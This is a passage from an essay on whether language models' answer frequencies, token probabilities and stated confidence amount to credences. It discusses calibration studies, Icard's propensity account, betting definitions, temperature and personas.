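If method A from the earlier example leads to the right answer 90% of the time and method B does so 20% of the time, the model should state 62% confidence before it starts. After answering, it should state 90% if it used A and 20% if it used B. Repeated sampling estimates the 62%, so a model that states 90% after using A may be perfectly calibrated even though the share of samples that give its answer is much lower.

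An experimenter can also combine repeated sampling with the confidence that the model states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) groups the answers from several runs, picks the largest group, and averages the confidence stated in those runs. It also computes a second measure, which weights each confidence the model could state by its token probability. If a model is 60% likely to state a confidence in the nineties and 40% likely to state one in the fifties, this measure is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79. The paper's calibration training raised the second measure's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88 on the kinds of question used in training.

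Reasoning does not reliably make agreement among samples more informative. Ding found that asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason in writing made it more accurate and reduced its calibration error on science questions from 0.30 to 0.22, but the correlation between agreement and correctness improved only marginally.

### Too few draws, repeated errors and several right answers

With few draws, the most common answer's share tends to be too high. If a model gives two answers equally often, the more common one in a sample of ten has an average share of 0.62. Wang, Xiao and colleagues correct for this by choosing the answer with half of the draws and measuring its share in the other half. This can make the share too low instead. If the true shares are 0.6 and 0.4, the less common answer gets the majority of five draws 32% of the time, so the share measured in the other half averages 0.54. In their experiments,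 the correction reduced the calibration error by at most 0.02, so most of the models' overconfidence had some other cause.

Drawing more answers does not help if a model keeps making the same mistake. In Ding's main study, 53 graduate students drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 40 of the 50 draws in 77% of cases, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate.

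Asking other models only partly solves this problem. Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller check of Claude models up to Opus 4.7, and some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. Some of the agreement on these multiple-choice questions also came from a preference for certain answer positions.

The opposite problem arises when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model names a headache drug 20 times, with 6 answers of acetaminophen, 12 of ibuprofen and 2 that are wrong. It is right 90% of the time, but the share for acetaminophen is only 0.3. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, measured this effect with 12,000 questions. For Llama 3.1 70B, the averages were:

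| Right answers per question | Accuracy | Sampled agreement | Token-based confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 51% | 78% | 95% |
| 2 | 55% | 49% | 76% | 95% |
| 4 | 60% | 40% | 73% | 93% |
| 6 | 62% | 36% | 71% | 92% |

Sampled agreement was closest to the model's accuracy on questions with one right answer, but it fell as the questions got easier. It fell nearly three times as much for the 70-billion-parameter model as for the 8-billion-parameter one, probably because the larger model answers more questions correctly.

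Wang, Ni and colleagues get better results on mixed questions by adding the probabilities of the different answers a model gives. In the headache example, adding the shares for acetaminophen and ibuprofen gives the correct 0.9. The 0.3 for acetaminophen is an accurate estimate of how often the model names that drug, but the model could still be almost certain that acetaminophen treats headaches.

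## When a tendency to sample counts as a belief

As the example of the headache drugs shows, how often an agent samples an answer is not always a credence in it. Philosophers disagree about what else a tendency to sample must have to count as a belief.

### Icard's propensity account

Icard expects any subjective probability to capture how likely something looks to the agent, respond to evidence, and combine with the agent's desires to guide action. On this account, a sampling propensity that does all this is a subjective probability, even if the agent stores no number. The propensities of Galton's box don't qualify because its pebbles don't respond to evidence or guide action.

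The furnished rooms show how a propensity could pass. Each node of Icard's network stands for one item in the room. The network repeatedly picks a node at random and switches it on with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

where s is the sum of the node's connection weights to the nodes that are already on. If s is 0, the probability is 0.5, and if s is 2, it is 0.88. After many steps, the nodes that are on describe one imagined room. To think about a room with a window and a lamp, the agent keeps those two nodes on and lets the others vary. The chair then appears in 81% of the rooms. If the agent keeps the stove and sink on instead, the chair appears in 24%. The evidence therefore changes what the agent imagines, and an agent looking for somewhere to sit can act on the result.

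Icard uses this account to answer three objections to the idea that minds contain probabilities. One is Harman's worry about storage, which the network with ten weights already addresses. Patrick Suppes objected in 1974 that one can always ask for another decimal place, and it does seem absurd to ask whether someone's credence in the chair is 0.81 or 0.81001. But a propensity is a physical quantity, so it can have an exact value even if neither the person nor a scientist can measure it exactly.

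The remaining objection is that people's judgements break the laws of probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people thought English words more likely to end in "ing" than to have n as their second-last letter, although every word that ends in "ing" has an n there. Icard suggests that people may search their memory separately for each kind of word, and that "ing" words come to mind more easily. The frequencies within each search would then be consistent, and the contradiction would come from comparing the two searches.

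The account has drawbacks. People cannot discover their credences by introspection, and a credence may change when a different wording leads someone to build a different model. Icard also gives up the usual rule that credences ought to obey the laws of probability, because the frequencies of a single sampler obey them automatically. The question becomes which model or procedure a person ought to use. The account also covers only intuitive judgements, so a doctor who works through test results with Bayes' rule has a subjective probability of another kind.

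Even some simple judgements don't fit the sampling account. If a die is red on five sides and green on the sixth, any sensible adult who has to guess the next roll will say red. Someone who drew one sample from an accurate model would say green a sixth of the time, and someone who followed the majority of three samples would still say green 7% of the time. Icard accepts that people do not sample in this case.

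A harder case is a hiker who meets a snake and may immediately imagine a bite, even where poisonous snakes are rare. Falk Lieder and colleagues proposed in 2014 that people deliberately oversample extreme outcomes. They estimated that without oversampling, someone deciding whether to text while driving would need 700 million samples for an even chance of imagining a disaster. Icard tentatively suggests that the hiker's mind does treat a bite as probable. That seems right if the hiker acts on whatever comes to mind. But if an agent corrects for the oversampling, as in importance sampling, its choices no longer reflect how often it draws each outcome. To make that correction, the agent also needs to know how much it oversamples each outcome, and a sampler alone does not provide that information.

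### Bets and internal states

The traditional alternative defines credences by behaviour, regardless of the mental process that produces it. For Bruno de Finetti, a person's credence in rain was the price they considered fair for a bet that pays $1 if it rains. Someone who would pay up to 70 cents has a credence of 0.7. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage derived credences from preferences between options more generally.

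An agent that acts on a single sample has no fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains. If it imagines rain, it will buy the bet at any price below $1, and otherwise it will refuse at any price. If its propensity to sample rain is 0.7, it therefore buys 70% of the time whether the bet costs 10 cents or 90. An agent that draws 100 samples from the same model buys 98% of the time at 60 cents and 1% of the time at 80 cents, much like someone with a credence of 0.7. Icard can say that both agents have this credence and that the single-sample agent uses it crudely. De Finetti would have to say that the single-sample agent has no stable credence.

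Icard objects that a theory based on bets doesn't suit processes such as vision, which estimates distances but has no preferences between gambles. Such a theory also doesn't explain how a brain produces the behaviour. Representationalists about belief look for that explanation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give the example of a chatbot that repeats a personal detail the user mentioned earlier. A representationalist would check whether some internal state carries that detail and helps produce the later answer. For a sampler, the corresponding question is whether any other process uses the samples.

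### Four ways to answer yes 70% of the time

Suppose four systems each answer a yes-or-no question 100 times, and each says yes 70 times:

- One is unsure whether a certain bridge opened before 1930.
- One imitates the public, 70% of whom believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.
- One answers "Is Georgia a country?" and assumes 70% of the time that the question is about the country, and otherwise that it is about the American state.
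- One has instructions to say yes with probability 70%.

All four have the same propensity to say yes, but only the first system has a credence of 0.7 in what it seems to be affirming. The imitator may be certain that the Wall is not visible from the Moon, and have a credence of 0.7 that the next person will say it is. The system with the Georgia question knows the geography but is unsure what the questioner means. The system with instructions need not have any credence. Unlike a definition based only on frequency, Icard's conditions can separate these cases, because they concern what the propensity responds to and what it guides.

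An experimenter can tell these systems apart by changing the situation. If the system with the bridge question receives evidence that is three times as likely if the answer is no, its odds of yes to no should fall from 7:3 to 7:9, so it should say yes 44% of the time. Similar evidence about the Wall should not change the imitator's answers unless the public has heard it too. The system asked about Georgia should say yes either always or never once it is told which Georgia is meant. Changing the instruction from 70% to 40% should affect only the system following it.

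Bets are less useful for telling the imitator from an uncertain agent. If the imitator copies people who are all certain of their opinions, it will accept a bet on yes in 70% of runs at any price below $1, and so will an uncertain agent that draws one sample per decision. The evidence test still works, since the uncertain agent's share of yes answers falls to 44% and the imitator's stays at 70%.

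### Keeling and Street on language models

Keeling and Street ask three questions about the claim that a language model is, say, 75% confident of something: whether researchers mean it literally, whether models have credences, and whether researchers' methods could measure them.

They think researchers who call a model confident usually mean it literally. The claim can't be shorthand for a next-token probability, since researchers describe models as confident about films and medicine as well as about which word comes next. Some researchers also worry that a model could learn to give well-calibrated numbers by imitating a careful expert. This worry makes sense only if they think the model has its own level of confidence, which those numbers might misrepresent.

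Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. Credences might explain how a model can navigate an imaginary space from text commands, but statistical patterns in language might explain it too. Researchers have also trained small classifiers, called probes, that use a model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones better than chance, so the activations must contain information about truth. But a probe would also succeed if it detected desires that happened to correlate with truth, and even if it detected something like belief, that state might not come in degrees, as credences do.

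Keeling and Street object to stated confidence because the software draws each token at random, so the model could have produced a different number. This objection is weak, because a bathroom scale with random error still measures weight, and they accept that repeated reports might be informative. Systematic error is a bigger problem, because averaging does not correct a small chat model whose stated confidence is close to 100% on almost every question.

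How consistently a model answers depends on the settings a user chooses, and Keeling and Street also see no established mechanism by which credences would show up in the frequencies of its answers. The work on base models offers part of one, since a model that gives an answer too often can predict its training text better by giving it less often. But this explains only why the model's frequencies match those in the training text. If 70% of the text repeats a myth, the model will learn to repeat it 70% of the time.

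Token probabilities raise the problem that they belong to words, while credences belong to propositions. Suppose the question is whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and a model gives these probabilities:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.42 |
| Sure | 0.14 |
| No | 0.24 |
| Probably | 0.12 |
| Unrelated tokens | 0.08 |

Taking the credence to be the probability of "Yes" gives 0.42, but this ignores "Sure". Adding the two gives 0.56, but this counts the unrelated tokens as doubt about Fincher. Dividing that sum by the total probability of yes and no answers gives 0.56 ÷ 0.80 = 0.7, but Keeling and Street object that "Probably" also expresses an attitude, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of saying it with the confidence it expresses. Rewording the question also changes all these numbers.

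Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, defend the version that gives 0.7. They count every way of agreeing or disagreeing, including whole phrases, but leave out expressions such as "I am quite sure", because these describe the model's own confidence. We can then ask whether that description is accurate. This seems a reasonable answer to the problem with "Probably", though not to the problem with rewording. If the model can agree in indefinitely many ways, or reasons before answering, the credence becomes a sum over texts, which the model may be unable to compute even though it can sample the texts.

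Hofweber and colleagues do not think that base models have beliefs, however. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas a state in a base model is defective only if it makes the model worse at predicting text. Training that rewards truthful answers can make truth a standard for a model's states. But base models' sampled answers are well calibrated, while post-trained models are often overconfident, so this view has the odd consequence that the models whose answer frequencies look most like good credences have no beliefs.

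In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reject this kind of argument. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth because doing so helped them reproduce. A model trained to predict text might similarly come to track the truth because doing so helps it predict.

### The temperature objection

A model that answers yes 70% of the time at temperature 1 would do so 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 60% of the time at temperature 2. Changing the temperature doesn't alter the model's weights or give it new evidence. Keeling and Street conclude that the frequencies can distort whatever credences the weights contain.

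They suggest sampling at temperature 1 without truncation, which reproduces the probabilities that the model learned in training. This is a good choice for a base model, because its training rewarded it for getting those probabilities right. It is less convincing after post-training, which usually rewards good answers regardless of their frequency. Temperature 1 is special only because of how the model was trained, and the weights alone are not enough to identify it. If an engineer doubles all the scores that the network's last layer produces and sets the temperature to 2, every probability stays the same.

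Another reply is that the believer is the whole system, including the sampling software and its settings. On this view, a user who changes the temperature changes the system's credences without giving it evidence, much as alcohol can make a person more confident. The view is consistent, but it implies that a system at temperature 0 is certain of every answer it gives, even one that would have a probability of only 51% at temperature 1. If the system also says it is 51% confident and refuses bets that someone certain of the answer would accept, it is hard to see what its certainty consists of.

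It may be better to treat temperature as part of how a system turns its credences into answers. Icard discusses a formula of the same form that psychologists use to describe people's choices, with a parameter for how reliably they choose the likelier option. Similarly, someone who imagines tomorrow's weather three times and goes with the majority predicts rain 78% of the time, although their model of the weather still produces rain 70% of the time.

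This works for one-token answers, because the network computes the 70% before the software draws a token. When a model reasons in writing, the temperature also affects every step of the reasoning, so it changes what the model considers as well as how it answers. In the earlier example with three methods, lowering the temperature changed which answer was most common. In such cases the model never computes a probability for its answer, so there is no number that stays the same when the temperature changes. The objection is therefore strongest in the cases where sampling matters most.

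### Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it has accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They were considering states that a probe could read from a network's activations, and they doubt that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs. Their standards can still be applied to a sampler.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things the system should know. For credences, researchers can measure this with the Brier score, the squared distance between the credence and the truth (1 or 0), where lower is better. An answer with a sampled share of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it is true and 0.49 if it is false. A sampler with well-calibrated and informative frequencies can pass this test, but accuracy alone is weak evidence of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes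 that classified over 80% of statements correctly, then fell to between 40% and 60% when the statements included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

Coherence requires a representation to follow the laws of probability, cover combinations of claims and stay the same when the claims are reworded. A sampler that produces whole rooms meets these requirements easily. Every room with a stove and a sink is also a room with a stove, so rooms with both can't be more common than rooms with a stove. A chatbot that answers each question in a new conversation isn't guaranteed to be coherent, because its answers don't describe a single imagined world. In the number-guessing tests, some models' yes answers implied probabilities that added up to almost zero.

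Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work for every subject. An experimenter can count answers the same way for every subject, but the counts can mean different things. An answer that appears in 30% of samples may reflect doubt, a choice among several good headache drugs, or an ambiguous question. The experimenter has to work out which before treating that share as a credence.

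To meet the use requirement, a system must rely on the representation when deciding what to do. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend testing this by intervention, for example by editing the activations that seem to mark a statement as true and checking whether the model's answers get worse. In the furnished rooms example, an experimenter could strengthen the connection between stoves and sinks. If the agent then not only mentioned stoves more often but also started looking for them in rooms with sinks, its samples would be guiding its actions.

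Many of the probabilities that a sampler defines cannot pass this test. An agent that relies on a few hundred draws acts the same whether an event has a probability of one in a million or one in a billion. The all-ones outcome of a large OR-gate circuit is an extreme example, because its exact probability makes no difference to what a bounded agent does. Calling that probability a credence stretches the meaning of the word, and the probability fails Icard's own condition that subjective probabilities guide action.

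### Predicting a model from a single credence

Interpretationism, as Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman describe it, holds that a system has beliefs and desires exactly when they predict its actions well enough, assuming it is rational. The view does not require any particular internal state.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether this is true of nine language models. They used 500 cases for each of three prediction tasks: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gives the higher result. For each case, they asked a model 16 separate questions, of which one asked for a probability, two for ratings and 13 for decisions. Some decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, an agent should act when the probability is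 above 1/3 if it is told to use that threshold, if missing a true case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or if a bet wins two points when the event happens and loses one when it doesn't.

They then tried to explain all 16 answers with one hidden number per case, z, which they interpreted as the model's credence. The probability of each decision could depend on z only through

log odds of acting = a + b × log odds of z

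where a and b are fixed for each question and b is positive. For the strongest models, a z inferred from some answers put other answers in the right order in 80% to 95% of comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power above chance that all the other answers gave together. Weaker models were less predictable, and often needed a higher credence to act when the decision was worded as a bet.

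This is good evidence that capable models have something like credences, and it partly answers Keeling and Street's doubts about stated confidence. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Freedman and Toni that models' stated credences break basic laws of probability, but inconsistent reports can still be useful measurements.

The results are less favourable to the idea that a model's credence is the frequency of its answers. All the answers were sampled at temperature 1. If a model acted on one sample from its credence, its chance of acting would rise steadily with z and would not depend on the stakes. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models come closer to acting if and only if z is above a threshold. The strongest model they show in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, also moved its threshold roughly as the instructions required. Such a model with a credence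 of 0.7 might say yes nearly every time, rather than 70% of the time, when the threshold is 1/3.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Some sceptics reject the earlier assumption that the models' outputs mean anything. In *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have meaning, and that language models lack those intentions. If they are right, a model that outputs "yes" 70 times has not expressed agreement 70 times. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) criticise arguments that try to debunk the idea that language models have minds. This disagreement is about what meaning and belief require, so measuring output frequencies more accurately is unlikely to settle it.

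### Choosing among characters

Even if a tendency to sample counts as a belief, the belief may not be the model's. Beckmann and Butlin list candidates for the believer, including the model, the hardware that runs it, the "virtual instance" that takes part in one conversation, and the persona, or character, the model adopts.

On what they call the simulators view, a model can play a wide range of characters, none of which is the model itself, and sampling partly determines which character speaks. If 70% of the likely characters would say yes and the rest no, all with complete certainty, then the 70% describes how characters are selected and isn't anyone's credence, as with the divided population. An experimenter could look for this by asking each speaker how sure it is. Characters who were certain would say so, whereas a single uncertain character would put the chance of yes at about 70%,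 whichever answer it had given.

Beckmann and Butlin describe a newer view that post-training creates one main character, a helpful assistant, whose behaviour the model predicts by default. If so, variation in the answers could reflect the assistant's own uncertainty. They cite evidence that certain directions in a model's activations control its character, which suggests that personas are more stable than temporary roles.

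When a model reasons before answering, it matters in practice whether the belief is attributed to the model or to a single run. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning. A run that has reasoned its way to 90% and one that has reached 20% seem to hold different credences. The share of all runs that give an answer may then describe the model's tendencies without being any single run's credence.

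The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything in a conversation lasts long enough to hold beliefs, because little except the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model carries forward much more than the transcript. When Llama 3 70B has read 100 tokens, its next step can draw on 64,000 connections to its earlier computations. They conclude that the virtual instance is a better candidate for holding beliefs than Birch allows.

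### Learning one's own credence by sampling

An agent with a sampler but no evaluator has to draw samples to learn its own credence. If it imagines tomorrow ten times and it rains in six of them, it will estimate its credence in rain as 0.6, even if its propensity to imagine rain is 0.7. On Icard's account, its credence was 0.7 all along, just as someone can be afraid of heights before noticing it. Theories based on preferences have a similar consequence, because people may not know what credences their choices imply.

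Lennertz, in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends a more demanding view, that a credence is a thought about how probable the evidence makes something. On this view, an agent that has never considered the probability of rain would have no credence about rain until it drew its samples. A well-known objection is that someone who knows a sealed report either strongly supports or strongly undermines a claim, but not which, may reasonably have a credence of about 0.5 while being sure that the evidence does not make the claim 50% probable. Lennertz answers by reinterpreting the thoughts involved.

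How the agent uses its samples seems more important. If it draws a new sample for each decision and then forgets it, 0.7 describes its behaviour over time, but no process in the agent uses that number. If it remembers "six out of ten" and relies on this for later decisions, it uses 0.6 and has begun to represent its belief explicitly, at least for this one question.

Coherence then becomes a real demand. Suppose the agent draws ten tomorrows to estimate the chance of rain and gets seven rainy ones, then draws ten more to estimate the chance of no rain and gets five dry ones. Its estimates are 0.7 and 0.5, which add up to 1.2. Hofweber and colleagues use a theorem that James Joyce proved in 1998 to explain what is wrong with this. For any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that are closer to the truth whatever happens. Here, 0.6 and 0.4 are better:

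| Credences in rain and no rain | Total Brier score if it rains | Total Brier score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The agent can avoid the problem by answering both questions from the same ten draws, since if seven are rainy, the other three are dry. But sharing draws can make some answers less accurate. In the medical model, only about 35 of 1,000 simulated patients have both a fever and a sore neck, so an estimate of the share of such patients who have influenza will typically be off by about 8 percentage points. Drawing 738 new patients who all have both symptoms reduces the typical error to about 2 points, but the new estimate may not agree with the agent's earlier ones.
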